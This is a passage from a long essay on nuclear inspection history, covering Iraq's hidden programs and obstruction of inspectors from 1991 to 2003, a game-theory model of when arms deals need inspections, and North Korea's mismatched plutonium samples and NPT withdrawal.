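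By Reiter's figures, the nuclear program grew after the Osirak raid from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Albright puts the cost of the enrichment work at more than $1 billion, so the $10 billion figure may be too high. He estimates that if Iraq had not invaded Kuwait, it would have made enough uranium for its first bomb by 1995 and for almost 20 by the end of the century.

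### One bomb from inspected fuel

Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, years before its own enrichment plants could supply the uranium for a bomb. It did have highly enriched uranium that France and the Soviet Union had supplied as fuel for its research reactors, but this was under IAEA safeguards. In mid-August the government decided to take the fuel for a bomb despite the safeguards. Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law and the minister in charge of the program, demanded a finished bomb within six months.

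According to Albright, the fuel held 39.5 kilograms of uranium, enriched to about 84 percent on average. Under the plan he describes, workers at Tuwaitha would cut up the fuel elements, dissolve them in acid and extract the uranium, at a rate of one element a day. A small cascade of 50 centrifuges at Rashdiya would raise the Soviet-supplied portion to 93 percent. Another team would turn the result into metal for the bomb.

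The extraction line was ready by mid-January 1991. Workers had cut the aluminum ends off one fuel element when the American-led coalition began bombing on January 17 and wrecked the building. The rest of the project was months behind. The centrifuge team lacked usable rotors, and the weapon designers had not finished the explosive lenses, the shaped charges that squeeze the uranium. Several inspectors later estimated that if Iraq had solved these problems, it could have completed a device by the end of 1991, perhaps by the middle of the year. Iraq never extracted any of the uranium, and the IAEA accounted for all of the fuel after the war.

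Iraq denied having considered such a diversion before the invasion. Albright is suspicious, partly because of a 1987 planning document for Tarmiya. Its author assumed that the plant would start with 1.7 tonnes of uranium enriched to 2.5 percent, and did not say where this would come from. Iraq owned 1.77 tonnes of Italian uranium enriched to 2.6 percent, which was under IAEA safeguards.

Safeguards are meant to catch this kind of cheating, and the next inspector to count the fuel would have found some missing. But a warning from the IAEA was unlikely to deter Iraq at that point, with an embargo already in force and a coalition army gathering on its border.

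### Did the 1981 raid slow Iraq down?

Many American officials believed that the Israeli raid had kept Saddam from having a bomb in 1991. Dick Cheney, the defense secretary during the Gulf War, thanked the pilots for making "our job easier." Reiter disagrees with this view but considers Jeremy Tamsett's defense of it the best argued. Tamsett argues that the loss of Osirak forced Iraq to switch from plutonium to uranium enrichment, which proved too hard, and that Iraq's lack of a bomb by 1991 shows the raid worked.

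Reiter objects that Tamsett assumed Osirak could make 25 kilograms of plutonium a year, about three times even the Israeli estimate. He also points out that plutonium alone would not have given Iraq a bomb by 1991, because its scientists still had not solved the problems of designing a weapon.

In *Revisiting Osirak*, Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer (2011) drew on new Iraqi sources and concluded that the raid had "mixed effects." It set off a covert weapons program "that did not previously exist," but it also pushed Iraq onto a harder and slower technical route. Jafar also told inspectors that the enrichment program could not have gone ahead without the attack. Braut-Hegghammer interviewed several of the scientists, and USC Dornsife quotes her description of their work before the raid as "both directionless and disorganized." In a Belfer Center policy brief, *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*,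 she adds that Iraq meant to use Osirak to gain experience in case it later acquired a better reactor that nobody inspected.

But Iraqi scientists had a motive to blame Israel for their bomb program, and not all the evidence fits their story. Albright reports that they were studying enrichment before the raid and had begun EMIS-related work in the 1970s. Part of his account relies on Khidhir Hamza, a former program official whose testimony is disputed. Albright himself came to think Hamza exaggerated. Saddam's 1975 speech is harder to dismiss. He wanted a bomb well before 1981, even if he had not yet organized a serious effort to get one.

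Nobody can know what Iraq would have done with Osirak intact. Inspectors might have frustrated it there, and it might then have started a secret program a few years later anyway. Braut-Hegghammer's middle position seems the most likely to be right. The raid removed a reactor that was probably a poor route to a bomb, and it gave Jafar the money and political support he had lacked. It also reassured outsiders who should have been worried. But State Department analysts predicted in August 1981 that Iraq would spend years evading inspectors in pursuit of nuclear weapons, according to The Independent's *Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor* (2021).

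### Why the inspectors missed it

Robert Kelley, who helped lead the inspections after the war, writes in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* (2023) that Iraq had three declared facilities. The IAEA did its job at these sites. Its inspectors compared the fuel with the records, and the two matched because the audit began with a list that Iraq had written.

Some of the hidden work took place at Tuwaitha, a site that inspectors visited. Four of the experimental EMIS machines stood in Building 80, and research on another enrichment method filled three large buildings, according to the Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb*. Iraq's safeguards agreement covered the uranium in all of these buildings, but routine inspectors had access only to agreed points in declared plants and had no right to enter other buildings on the site.

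Iraq used even an inspected reactor for its hidden program. Its scientists made uranium fuel themselves, irradiated it in the Soviet-supplied reactor and secretly extracted 2.7 grams of plutonium. An audit of nuclear stocks could not have revealed this, because the uranium had never appeared in the accounts.

The IAEA would have needed both Iraq's agreement and a reason to suspect a particular place to carry out a special inspection. Kelley writes that the agency did not normally look for undeclared sites at the time, and that it had in practice forfeited its right to special inspections by not using it for decades.

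Inspectors also had very little information. The IAEA wrote in 1992 that before the war there had been press speculation about secret work but "no hard information," and that national governments held what little more existed. Kelley gives the example of a fertilizer plant at Al Qaim that was secretly producing uranium concentrate. The United States knew about it and bombed it on the third night of the air war, but the IAEA did not know. Governments' knowledge was also incomplete, and coalition aircraft never bombed Rashdiya, the center of the centrifuge program.

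### What changed afterward

After the war, inspectors with much stronger powers uncovered the EMIS program, and its size shocked them. The IAEA had assumed that a state's declaration was a reasonable starting point, and it now had to look for what a state had left out. The Institute for Science and International Security describes reforms to how the agency gathered information, carried out inspections and analyzed samples.

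Environmental sampling let inspectors detect undeclared work. Enriching uranium releases microscopic particles that settle on walls and benches and are very hard to clean away completely. Inspectors wipe these surfaces with a cloth, and a laboratory can measure the isotopes in individual particles from it. The machines in Building 80 typically produced uranium with up to 8 percent uranium-235, a level that does not occur in nature, so a single cloth wiped there would probably have exposed the program.

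Sampling works only if inspectors know where to take samples. The IAEA therefore began regularly using outside information, including satellite images, trade records and intelligence from governments. This helped with the problem of Al Qaim, but it made the agency partly dependent on what those governments chose to share.

The model Additional Protocol of May 1997 offered inspectors the access to neighboring buildings they had lacked at Tuwaitha. The IAEA's *Statement to the Fifty-second Session of the United Nations General Assembly* said the protocol would give inspections "added teeth." But around 2001, the Institute for Science and International Security described the new system as difficult, expensive and not yet in wide use.

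## Iraq from 1991 to 2003: obstruction after the weapons were gone

Iraq got rid of most of its banned weapons within months of losing the Gulf War, but it kept obstructing inspectors for years afterward. In 2003 the United States and its allies invaded to remove weapons that Iraq no longer had. Historians know an unusual amount about the Iraqi side because Saddam Hussein recorded his meetings and American forces captured the tapes. They still disagree about why a government with so little left to hide kept obstructing inspectors.

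### The terms of the ceasefire

UN Security Council Resolution 687, of April 3, 1991, set the terms of the Gulf War ceasefire. Iraq had to give up its chemical and biological weapons, its missiles with a range above 150 kilometers, and its nuclear weapons program. The resolution created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to handle the chemical, biological, and missile work, and the IAEA set up an Iraq Action Team to handle the nuclear work. In August the Council demanded that Iraq give both bodies "immediate, unconditional, and unrestricted access."

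These inspectors could go far beyond the agreed points in declared plants to which the IAEA had been limited at Tuwaitha. Charles Duelfer was a senior UNSCOM official and later led the American search for Iraq's weapons. In *Coercive Disarmament in Iran*, he classes the arrangement as coercive disarmament rather than arms control, because Iraq never volunteered for it. Iraq could not freely sell its oil until the inspectors reported that it had complied. Because Resolution 687 was a ceasefire and not a peace treaty, the coalition could also resume bombing if Iraq broke the terms.

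In October 1991 the Council added long-term monitoring with no end date, which Iraq rejected for two years. *Regime Strategic Intent* (2004), part of the Duelfer report, says Saddam did not expect any of this to last and thought sanctions would end within three years. The American-led Iraq Survey Group wrote the report after interviewing captured officials and going through their files following the 2003 invasion.

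### Hiding the program, then destroying it

At first Saddam meant to keep the nuclear program. Obeidi, the head of the centrifuge team, recalled an order to resume it soon after the ceasefire. Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law, told Jafar how to draft Iraq's declaration to the IAEA: "Don't write about anything except the activities that are known already." *Sanctions with Inspectors*, a study that draws on Saddam's tapes, finds that Iraq followed the same rule in most of its disclosures over the next four years.

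Iraq began with a denial that was easy to disprove. It claimed that it had never had any nuclear material, although the IAEA had been checking its reactor fuel for years (Forden, 2018, *Designing Denuclearization Regimes*).

In late June 1991, inspectors searched for large, undeclared magnets that Iraq had used to enrich uranium. Soldiers kept them out of a military site near Fallujah. The inspectors saw trucks leaving by another gate, chased them and photographed the equipment on board while the soldiers fired into the air. Iraq admitted to the enrichment program about a week later.

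Saddam had not expected inspections this thorough. In July he ordered Kamel to destroy large numbers of undeclared weapons in secret. The CIA later judged, in a passage quoted in *Sanctions with Inspectors*, that Iraq wanted to "make its inaccurate assertions of no programs correct in a legalistic sense." Iraq had told the UN that the weapons did not exist, and most of them were soon destroyed. But officials also destroyed most of the records that could have shown what had happened to the weapons. Amir al-Saadi, one of Saddam's advisers, later thought this decision had hurt Iraq about as much as the invasion of Kuwait.

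Obeidi also had orders to disguise the centrifuge laboratory at Rashdiya, so his people stripped it to the studs, removed the topsoil and built a replica without detectable traces of enriched uranium. Saddam did want to keep his scientists, and according to his secretary, he told them to "preserve plans in their minds."

In September 1991 the Action Team found documents in Baghdad that described Iraq's work on a bomb. Iraqi officials would not let the inspectors leave with them, and the team stayed in the car park for four days until Iraq gave way. The Americans came to call this pattern of obstructing and then yielding "cheat and retreat." Iraq sometimes preferred to lose a site rather than explain it. At Al-Atheer, where Iraqis had worked on weapon design, inspectors said Iraq could either give better answers about the site's purpose or have eight buildings demolished, and Saddam chose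 demolition.

Saddam believed he was making large concessions. In August 1991 he complained to his advisers that he had "given them everything" and received "not even a piece of bread" in return. But he had made the largest concession in secret, so the governments he expected to reward him did not know about it.

### Kamel's defection

In November 1993 Iraq finally accepted long-term monitoring, hoping that sanctions would end, but they stayed in place. A year later Saddam massed troops near Kuwait to try to get the sanctions lifted, then backed down. France and Russia wanted to ease sanctions in steps as Iraq complied, while the United States and Britain insisted on complete disarmament first.

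By 1995, the main gap in Iraq's disclosures was biological weapons. UNSCOM suspected a program because Iraq's statements were inconsistent. At a recorded meeting in May, Tariq Aziz, the deputy prime minister, proposed admitting that a program had existed, so that France and Russia would have something to defend. Kamel advised against revealing that Iraq had put biological agents into weapons. In July, Iraq admitted producing the agents in bulk but denied putting them into weapons.

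In August 1995 Kamel fled to Jordan after a family feud and began talking to inspectors and American intelligence. He described biological warheads for missiles and Iraq's 1990 attempt to make a bomb from inspected reactor fuel. Within about a week, the Iraqi official who dealt with inspectors had listed every weapons program Kamel knew about, marking which ones Iraq had declared, and Iraq then disclosed the rest.

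To save face, Iraq blamed Kamel for the concealment. Officials packed papers, microfiches, computer disks and videotapes into boxes, locked them in a henhouse on Kamel's chicken farm, and hinted to the inspectors that they should look there. Kamel returned to Iraq in February 1996 on the promise of a pardon, and his relatives killed him within days.

The CIA concluded in 2004 that the chicken farm disclosure had been a genuine attempt to reveal what Iraq had hidden, and that major concealment had ended in 1995. At the time, nearly everyone outside Iraq concluded the opposite. Iraq had just shown that it could hide a weapons program for four years and that it confessed only when caught. UNSCOM reasonably asked what else Iraq was hiding. From then on, UNSCOM planned many of its inspections more to find documents and the people who had organized the concealment than to find weapons.

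### Palaces, bodyguards and spies

The Special Security Organization and the Special Republican Guard, which had moved and hidden banned equipment in the early 1990s, also protected Saddam's life, so investigating the concealment brought inspectors to his guards. His palaces were large enough to hide a laboratory, but he lived in them, and an inspector who walked through one would learn something about how to reach him.

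Iraq increasingly blocked inspectors from visiting places such as the presidential palaces. In early 1998 the UN secretary general negotiated special rules for inspecting the palaces, which delayed the break between Iraq and the inspectors by a few months.

Saddam's suspicions of the inspectors were well founded. Coe and Vaynman write in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019) that the CIA penetrated inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. In January 1999, after the inspectors had left, American officials told reporters that the United States had collected intelligence through UNSCOM. Iraq already knew at least part of this because it had been intercepting the inspectors' calls and faxes. Other governments remembered the episode, and Iran later claimed that inspection data had helped its attackers.

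The United States also became more open about wanting Saddam gone. In March 1997 Secretary of State Madeleine Albright called for a change of government in Iraq and rejected the view that sanctions should end once Iraq had disarmed. Congress made Saddam's removal official policy in October 1998. By that year the UN's Oil-for-Food Program, which let Iraq sell oil to buy food and medicine, was bringing in about $5 billion a year, so Iraq needed the inspectors' approval less than before.

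Saddam told his advisers that they could have "sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors." Iraq stopped cooperating in August 1998, resumed in November under threat of attack, and then stopped again. Shortly before the final break, Saddam complained that Iraq had met 95 percent of the demands in three years and might spend ten more on the last 5 percent. He then assured his colleagues that he was not hiding anything from them: "We have nothing; not even one screw."

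The inspectors left on December 16, and the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four days. Saddam later regarded these strikes as the worst he could expect from the West, which may help explain why he so badly underestimated the danger in 2003.

### The last inspections

In December 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). Iraq kept it out for almost three years. After President George W. Bush began preparing for war, Iraq agreed in September 2002 to readmit inspectors, with conditions. According to the Heritage Foundation's *Disarming Iraq*, which favored a hard line, these included respect for Iraq's sovereignty, the same disarmament rules for Israel, and no new Security Council resolution that changed Iraq's earlier agreements with the UN.

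The Council passed one anyway in November. Resolution 1441 gave inspectors access to every site and the right to interview scientists. In December Iraq submitted an 11,807-page declaration. Hans Blix, the Swedish diplomat who led UNMOVIC, later recalled an "almost frantic" Iraqi effort to find evidence and produce people to interview. His inspectors found missiles that could fly about 30 kilometers beyond the permitted range, and began having them destroyed.

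*A Case for Concern, Not a Case for War* (MERIP, January 2003) quoted Blix as telling the Council that "Iraq has on the whole cooperated rather well," and that his inspectors did not contend that banned weapons remained. He could not rule them out either, because Iraq still could not account for everything it had once made. Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, asked for more time.

The two men went to Baghdad in February to urge the Iraqis to be more forthcoming. Over dinner, an Iraqi official told Blix, "You cannot help us, because this war is going to happen." He was probably right. Bush had announced in April 2002 that Saddam had to go. In March 2003 he publicly gave Saddam 48 hours to leave Iraq, but he had already said in private that American forces would go in even if Saddam left.

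The Iraq Survey Group found no stockpiles and judged that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991. In a passage quoted by The Independent, it wrote that Iraq's ability to rebuild a nuclear weapons program had "progressively decayed" since that year. It also concluded that Saddam wanted to restart his programs once sanctions were gone, which would mean American officials were right about Iraq's intentions despite being wrong about its weapons. The evidence for this conclusion is weaker. It consists largely of what officials in custody had heard or inferred, and nobody found a written plan.

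### Proving that something no longer exists

The inspectors had to determine whether Iraq was making weapons and whether it still had any from before 1991. Monitoring could largely settle the first question, and at times inspectors were watching nearly 200 sites for biological work alone. But cameras in factories could not detect old weapons buried in a field.

In November 1995 Aziz told Saddam that it had "been proven that we produced 200 bombs," and that now "we must prove that they have been destroyed." A single surviving invoice can show that a bomb existed, but showing that it was destroyed takes a destruction log, fragments that match the log, or witnesses whom outsiders trust. Suppose Iraq had blown up 200 bombs in a pit, and inspectors dug up recognizable pieces of 150. The other 50 might be in the same pit, too broken to count, or in a warehouse. Iraq had burned the records that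 could have settled the question, and few people would believe an Iraqi witness who had reason to fear Saddam.

A full accounting is hard even for honest governments. South Africa gave up its bombs voluntarily and briefed inspectors in detail, yet Forden reports that accounting for all its uranium took at least 13 years. Forden recommends that inspectors instead aim for a "technically coherent picture" by gathering facts from many independent sources, such as production logs, shipping records, employment files and the sizes of casting molds, and looking for contradictions. This makes a false history hard to sustain, because physics and engineering connect the details to one another.

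The IAEA reached such a picture of Iraq's nuclear program and found no indication that Iraq had made a weapon. But someone has to decide how many unanswered questions are acceptable, and Forden admits that this decision is partly political. After Kamel's defection, the American government would accept very few.

Some scholars conclude that inspections could never have cleared Iraq, but Coe and Vaynman argue that enough inspectors, watching every possible site continuously, would have satisfied the United States. They cite the Iraq Survey Group as proof that this was affordable. The comparison is weak because no government would accept the kind of access the survey group had without first losing a war. The group worked in a country under military occupation and could jail scientists while it questioned them.

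A government could easily repeat Iraq's mistake with an AI system. If it quietly deleted a model and the logs of where its copies had gone, it might truthfully say the model was gone but be unable to prove it.

### Was Saddam bluffing?

*Regime Strategic Intent* sets out the best-known explanation for Iraq's behavior, deterrence by doubt. Saddam believed that chemical weapons had saved him in the 1980s war with Iran, and that the threat of them had kept the coalition out of Baghdad in 1991. He needed the UN to think he had disarmed so that it would end sanctions, but he wanted Iran to remain unsure. By this account, he never reconciled these aims. In custody, he compared inspections to a blow on the wrist that disables the whole arm, because they would expose Iraq's weakness to its enemies.

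A contributor to the political science blog Duck of Minerva argues that Saddam had every reason to come clean by the fall of 2002, when war was clearly coming, so if he did not, his audience must have been Iran and Iraq's own Shiite majority. Duelfer adds in The Foreign Service Journal (2010) that Saddam knew he had no weapons and assumed the Americans must know it too, which makes a bluff seem less reckless.

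Most of the evidence on whether Saddam was bluffing about having weapons comes from prisoners talking after the fact. Ali Hassan al-Majid, a senior official and Saddam's cousin, said that Saddam did not want to look weak, but also that he never discussed deception as a policy. *Sanctions with Inspectors* found no new support for a bluff in the captured records. Coe and Vaynman go further and, citing the political scientist Gregory Koblentz, say that ample evidence contradicts it. Iraq also officially denied having such weapons, which makes a bluff less plausible, although a denial that nobody believes can still frighten a neighbor. Saddam may well have enjoyed Iran's uncertainty, but it is much less likely that he obstructed inspectors in order to create it.

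### The cheater's dilemma

*Cheater's Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2020) describes the choices facing a government that has already lied. If Iraq revealed more about its old programs, it would confirm that it had cheated, and sanctions would probably stay. Continued denial would leave gaps in its story, and sanctions would stay anyway. This fits well with the events of 1995, when Iraq made its fullest disclosure and the inspectors trusted it less afterward. In 2002 the stakes were higher, because every new admission of past deception would strengthen the American case for war.

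Braut-Hegghammer also describes a principal-agent problem, in which a leader (the principal) relies on subordinates (the agents) who have their own interests and whom he cannot fully monitor. In 1991 Kamel had said he would order scientists to hide evidence of the biological program in their homes. A few years later the government wanted such papers back. Its officials had to guess whether the new order was sincere, and whether they would be thanked or imprisoned for handing over a forgotten box.

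The government's orders show how poor its control was. At least one employee of the military industries had to sign a promise to obey UN restrictions, on pain of death, in 1993, in 1994 or 1995, and again in 1999. In 1997, two years after Iraq had supposedly disclosed everything, the minister ordered everyone to certify that they had no weapons documents, and his scientists turned in rooms full of them. Inspectors who found a stray document could not tell whether a frightened engineer had kept it or it was part of a national conspiracy. Braut-Hegghammer argues that even in the months before the invasion, the regime had far more trouble making its own people cooperate than outsiders realized.

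*Sanctions with Inspectors* accepts most of this but objects that it blames Iraqi mismanagement too much. A threat works only if the target believes that complying will end the punishment, and American officials repeatedly said that it would not. This "assurance dilemma" explains 1996 to 1998 well, when the tapes show Saddam and his advisers losing hope that any disclosure would end sanctions. As the author admits, it does not explain why Saddam let inspectors back in during 2002, when he had less hope than ever. A simpler explanation is that an invasion was much worse than sanctions, and by then Iraq had nothing to lose by being searched.

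### Protecting Saddam

Koblentz argues that Iraq obstructed weapons inspectors in the late 1990s to protect Saddam and the regime's security services from them. According to Coe and Vaynman's summary of his evidence, nearly all the visits Iraq obstructed involved palaces, the Special Security Organization or similar places, and on the tapes Saddam and his officials discuss whether granting the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. The danger was real, since the United States was encouraging coups and uprisings throughout these years.

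This explains where Iraq resisted, which the other accounts do not. A government that merely feared embarrassment, or wanted to puzzle Iran, would have had no special reason to defend its bodyguards' offices. It does not explain the early years, when Iraq was hiding weapons and documents. The same men had both guarded Saddam and hidden weapons, so when a guard blocked a door in 1997, inspectors could not tell from his behavior whether he was protecting Saddam's bedroom or a box of missile parts. Senior American officials assumed he was guarding weapons, even though some of their own analysts suggested he might be protecting Saddam.

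The explanations fit different years. From 1991 to 1995 Iraq lied mainly because it feared the consequences of confessing, though at first it also hoped to rebuild. From 1996 to 1998 it obstructed inspectors mostly to protect Saddam, and it no longer expected a reward for cooperating. By 2002 it was largely cooperating, but because of its earlier lies and missing records, it could offer little that anyone would believe.

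### When a deal can work without inspectors

Coe and Vaynman turn the problem of Saddam's palaces into a general theory. In their model, one state might secretly arm, and another would respond with war, sanctions or an arms race. Both would be better off with a deal in which the first state does not arm and the second rewards it. The first question is whether such a deal can survive without inspections, when the second state has only its own spies and satellites. It can if

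δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ(W − V)

| Symbol | Meaning | Example value |
|---|---|---|
| δ | How much a payoff in the next period is worth compared with the same payoff now | 0.95 |
| λ | Chance that a secret effort to arm succeeds in a given period | 0.05 |
| τ | Chance that the other state detects the effort in a given period | To be found |
| S | Surplus: what the two states together save by having a deal | 2 |
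| k | Cost of trying to arm for one period | 0.1 |
| W | What the arming state can expect once it has the new weapon | W − V = 10 |
| V | What the arming state gets if the deal collapses and the other side punishes it | (see above) |

The right side is the temptation to cheat. The state pays k now and, with probability λ, gains the difference between being armed and being punished. The left side is the expected loss from cheating. The other state can offer a reward of at most S for good behavior, and it withdraws the reward if it discovers the cheating, either because the effort succeeds and the new weapon becomes known, or because the effort fails and is detected. The deal holds when the expected loss is at least as large as the temptation.

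The example values are invented to show how the condition behaves. Everything in dispute is worth 1 per period, or 20 in total when δ is 0.95. The surplus of 2 is a tenth of that total, and the weapon's value of 10 is half. The temptation is −0.1 + 0.95 × 0.05 × 10 = 0.375. The expected loss is 0.95 × (0.05 + 0.95τ) × 2, or 0.095 + 1.805τ. Setting the two equal gives τ = 0.155, so the other state must have about a 16 percent chance per period of catching the effort.

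That is not a demanding standard. At this detection rate, a state that kept trying would still get its weapon before being caught about one time in four, but that chance is not worth losing the deal.

Suppose the state has better scientists and λ doubles to 0.10. The temptation rises to 0.85, the expected loss becomes 0.19 + 1.71τ, and the required detection rate more than doubles, to about 39 percent, because the cheater's prospects have improved while what it stands to lose has stayed the same. A larger surplus lowers the required rate, to about 5 percent if λ is back at 0.05 and S rises to 4.

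Iraq was a bad candidate for a deal of this kind. It had kept its scientists, so a new weapons effort might have succeeded quickly. American intelligence had missed most of the nuclear program before 1991 and had learned the full extent of the biological one only after a quarrel in Saddam Hussein's family, so the United States needed inspectors.

### How inspections can break a deal

Coe and Vaynman show that if inspections revealed only whether a state was arming, some level of openness would always support a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. The inspected state would have no reason to refuse, since it would gain from the deal and lose nothing by being watched.

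But inspectors also see where the guards stand, which buildings matter and how well the army is equipped. This information improves the other state's prospects if it attacks. Past a certain point, attacking becomes more attractive than keeping the deal. The inspected state can foresee this, so it refuses to open up that far. It can also shut the inspectors out first and arm afterward, which gives up surprise but denies the other side an easy target.

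A deal therefore needs enough openness to deter cheating, but not so much that it invites an attack. Sometimes one side needs to see more than the other can safely show, and then no inspection scheme will work. Coe and Vaynman think this was the case in Iraq. The United States could not be confident without seeing the palaces and the security service, and Saddam could not show them to a government that was trying to overthrow him.

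The severity of the problem depends on what else is in the building. In the 1980s the United States first proposed inspecting Soviet missile sites "anytime, anywhere," then realized that it would not want Soviet inspectors in its own factories on those terms. The treaty they signed in 1987 was much narrower. At one missile plant, inspectors used a sensor that detected whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. A neutral inspectorate that reports only whether a state is complying might also help, if both sides trust it. UNSCOM was supposed to be neutral, but the CIA's use of it gave Iraq a good reason to refuse inspections.

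Coe and Vaynman conclude that without this trade-off Iraq would have accepted full inspections and there would have been no war. That is probably too strong, because it assumes the United States would have settled for disarmament. For much of the period, American leaders said they wanted a different government in Iraq. Saddam accepted very intrusive inspections in 2002, and the United States still invaded.

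The model also leaves out false alarms, the error that mattered most in the end. It assumes that the watching state may miss a secret program but never believes in one that does not exist. Coe and Vaynman acknowledge that frequent false alarms would make any deal harder to sustain, because a state might comply and be punished anyway. They also describe how American intelligence agencies concluded in 2002, almost entirely by presumption, that Iraq was still pursuing banned weapons. Iraq was known to be good at hiding things, so the agencies were not surprised to find no direct evidence, and an inspection that found nothing did little to change the views of analysts who reasoned this way.

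## North Korea from 1985: leaving the treaty

North Korea is the only state that has announced its withdrawal from the NPT, which it did twice. In 1993 it gave notice but stopped the withdrawal one day before it would have taken effect. It left in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb within four years. Between the two announcements, it kept its plutonium plants shut under inspection for about eight years. North Korea is therefore both the clearest case of exit and one of the best examples of a monitored halt.

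### Six years without inspectors

North Korea joined the treaty on December 12, 1985. According to *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA* (Fischer, 1997), an extract from the IAEA's official history, the Soviet Union reportedly made this a condition of selling the North power reactors, which it never delivered. New members have 18 months to bring a safeguards agreement into force. North Korea took more than six years, and set political conditions in the meantime. KCNA, its state news agency, later wrote that the national assembly had approved the agreement on the premise that no NPT member would deploy nuclear weapons on the Korean peninsula. The United States had kept such weapons in South Korea for decades.

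During the wait, North Korea started up a small reactor at Yongbyon, about 100 kilometers north of the capital, Pyongyang. It produced about 5 megawatts of electricity, ran on natural uranium, and was similar to the reactors that made plutonium for Britain's first warheads. No inspector saw the reactor during its first six years.

The safeguards agreement finally took effect on April 10, 1992, and North Korea submitted its initial declaration on May 4. The declaration listed the reactor, two much larger ones under construction, and a "radiochemical laboratory" that was really a reprocessing plant. It also listed about 100 grams of plutonium. North Korean officials said they had extracted all of it from a few damaged fuel rods in a single campaign in 1990.

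### Two gloves that didn't match

Inspectors sampled the plutonium and the waste, and wiped the insides of the glove boxes, the sealed cabinets in which technicians handle purified plutonium. The IAEA had adopted these methods after its failure in Iraq.

One test gave the age of the plutonium. Reactor plutonium includes a little plutonium-241, half of which decays into americium-241 in about 14.3 years. Reprocessing removes the americium, so newly separated plutonium has almost none, and the amount that has built up since then shows how long ago the separation took place:

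americium-241 ÷ remaining plutonium-241 = 2^(years ÷ 14.3) − 1

The ratio of americium-241 to plutonium-241 is about 0.05 one year after separation, 0.10 after two years and 0.16 after three. Plutonium from a single campaign should all be the same age, but the analyses pointed to campaigns in 1989, 1990 and 1991, according to *North Korean Plutonium Production* (Albright, 1994).

Another test compared the plutonium with the waste. The longer fuel stays in a reactor, the larger the share of plutonium-240 in its plutonium, so plutonium and waste from the same rods should match. North Korea's did not, and Hans Blix, then head of the IAEA, told the Security Council that they were "like two gloves which don't match" (IAEA, 1993). The mismatch meant there had to be both plutonium and waste that North Korea had not declared.

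The samples could not show how much plutonium was missing. It might be a few tens of grams if it came from an old Soviet research reactor, or it could be several kilograms if North Korea had unloaded much of the Yongbyon reactor's first core. Albright put the possible total at 6 to 13 kilograms, enough for one or perhaps two bombs, but warned that such estimates might be high because nobody wanted to guess too low.

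North Korea replied that waste from a small experiment in 1975 had mixed with the newer waste, and that the IAEA had misjudged how evenly the fuel had burned. Some American and IAEA officials thought this could explain a few of the discrepancies, but not the measurements from the glove boxes.

Outsiders still do not know whether North Korea removed all, part or none of the reactor's core during a shutdown of 70 to 100 days in 1989. *Reconstructing North Korea's Plutonium Production History with Bayesian Inference-Based Reprocessing Waste Analysis* (Jung, Bosse and Göttsche, 2025) simulated both a full unloading in 1989 and none before 1994, and found that the mixture of isotopes in the reprocessing waste could distinguish between the two. But this would require access to sample the waste, which North Korea refused in 1993.

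### The landscaped waste site

In the fall of 1992 the United States gave the IAEA satellite pictures of two sites at Yongbyon that North Korea had not declared. One had the pattern of round and square holes found at waste stores for Soviet research reactors, and Blix noted that it closely resembled the one at Tuwaitha in Iraq. Later pictures showed that workers had tried to hide the store by covering it with earth, planting trees and shrubs on top, and removing all trace of the road. The declared waste site nearby was new and hardly used.

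The other place was a 50-meter-long building near the reprocessing plant. Inspectors had visited it in September, before they had the pictures, and seen a one-story building with some military equipment inside. The older images showed two stories, and trenches that might have held pipes from the plant. North Korea had since piled earth around the lower floor.

Blix explained that the waste mattered because it was much harder to hide than the plutonium. A few kilograms of plutonium take up no more room than a fist, but separating each kilogram leaves about 200 cubic meters of waste. At that rate, even 6 kilograms would have left 1,200 cubic meters.

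North Korea had earlier invited IAEA officials to visit any site they liked, but it now refused access to these two, arguing that both were military and that the agency was relying on a hostile state's espionage. On February 9, 1993, Blix formally requested a special inspection, the first the IAEA had sought at an undeclared site. The Board looked at the pictures in a closed session, declared access "essential and urgent" on February 25, and asked Blix to report back within a month.

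### One day short of leaving

On March 12 North Korea gave notice that it was leaving the NPT. In a statement reproduced in the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), it blamed an American and South Korean military exercise and the demand for a special inspection. It argued that if it gave in, the United States would demand "the opening of one military site today and another tomorrow."

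Saddam Hussein had a similar fear about his palaces, but North Korea's is less convincing because both North Korean sites were inside a nuclear complex and Blix offered to discuss ways to protect military secrets.

Blix replied that the safeguards agreement stayed in force during the three-month notice period, but North Korea still refused to admit inspectors. On April 1 the Board found it in non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council. The year before, the Council's members had declared that they would take "appropriate measures" against violations. On May 11 the Council invited North Korea to comply, with China and Pakistan abstaining.

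The United States then negotiated directly with North Korea. C. Kenneth Quinones, the American note-taker, describes the final session in New York in *VOA Note #13* (Quinones, 2008). Kang Sok-ju, the chief North Korean negotiator, liked to stall and create a crisis at the last minute. The Americans wanted a promise to stay in the treaty. Li Yong-ho, one of Kang's aides, suggested that North Korea "suspend" its withdrawal instead, and the Americans agreed. The joint statement of June 11 (PA-X database of peace agreements) let North Korea suspend its withdrawal for "as long as it considers necessary."

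Kang also took Robert Gallucci, the chief American negotiator, aside and told him that talks could go no further if the United States kept using the term "special inspection." Gallucci agreed to stop using it. North Korea had only agreed to delay leaving the treaty, and the demand for special inspections, which had set off the crisis, was no longer part of the negotiations.

### The reactor core

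North Korea now claimed a "unique" status, neither fully in the treaty nor out of it. In a letter circulated by the UN Security Council (1994), it said it owed only the inspections needed for "continuity of safeguards." The IAEA insisted that the whole agreement still applied, but for several months its inspectors could not get in at all.

In the spring of 1994 North Korea shut down the reactor to unload its fuel. This was the last good chance to learn what had happened in 1989, because rods in place since 1986 would be more heavily irradiated than any replacements. The inspectors wanted to select a few hundred rods from known positions in the core. North Korea refused, but offered to let them sample the rods later from the storage pond, where nobody could tell which part of the core a rod had come from.

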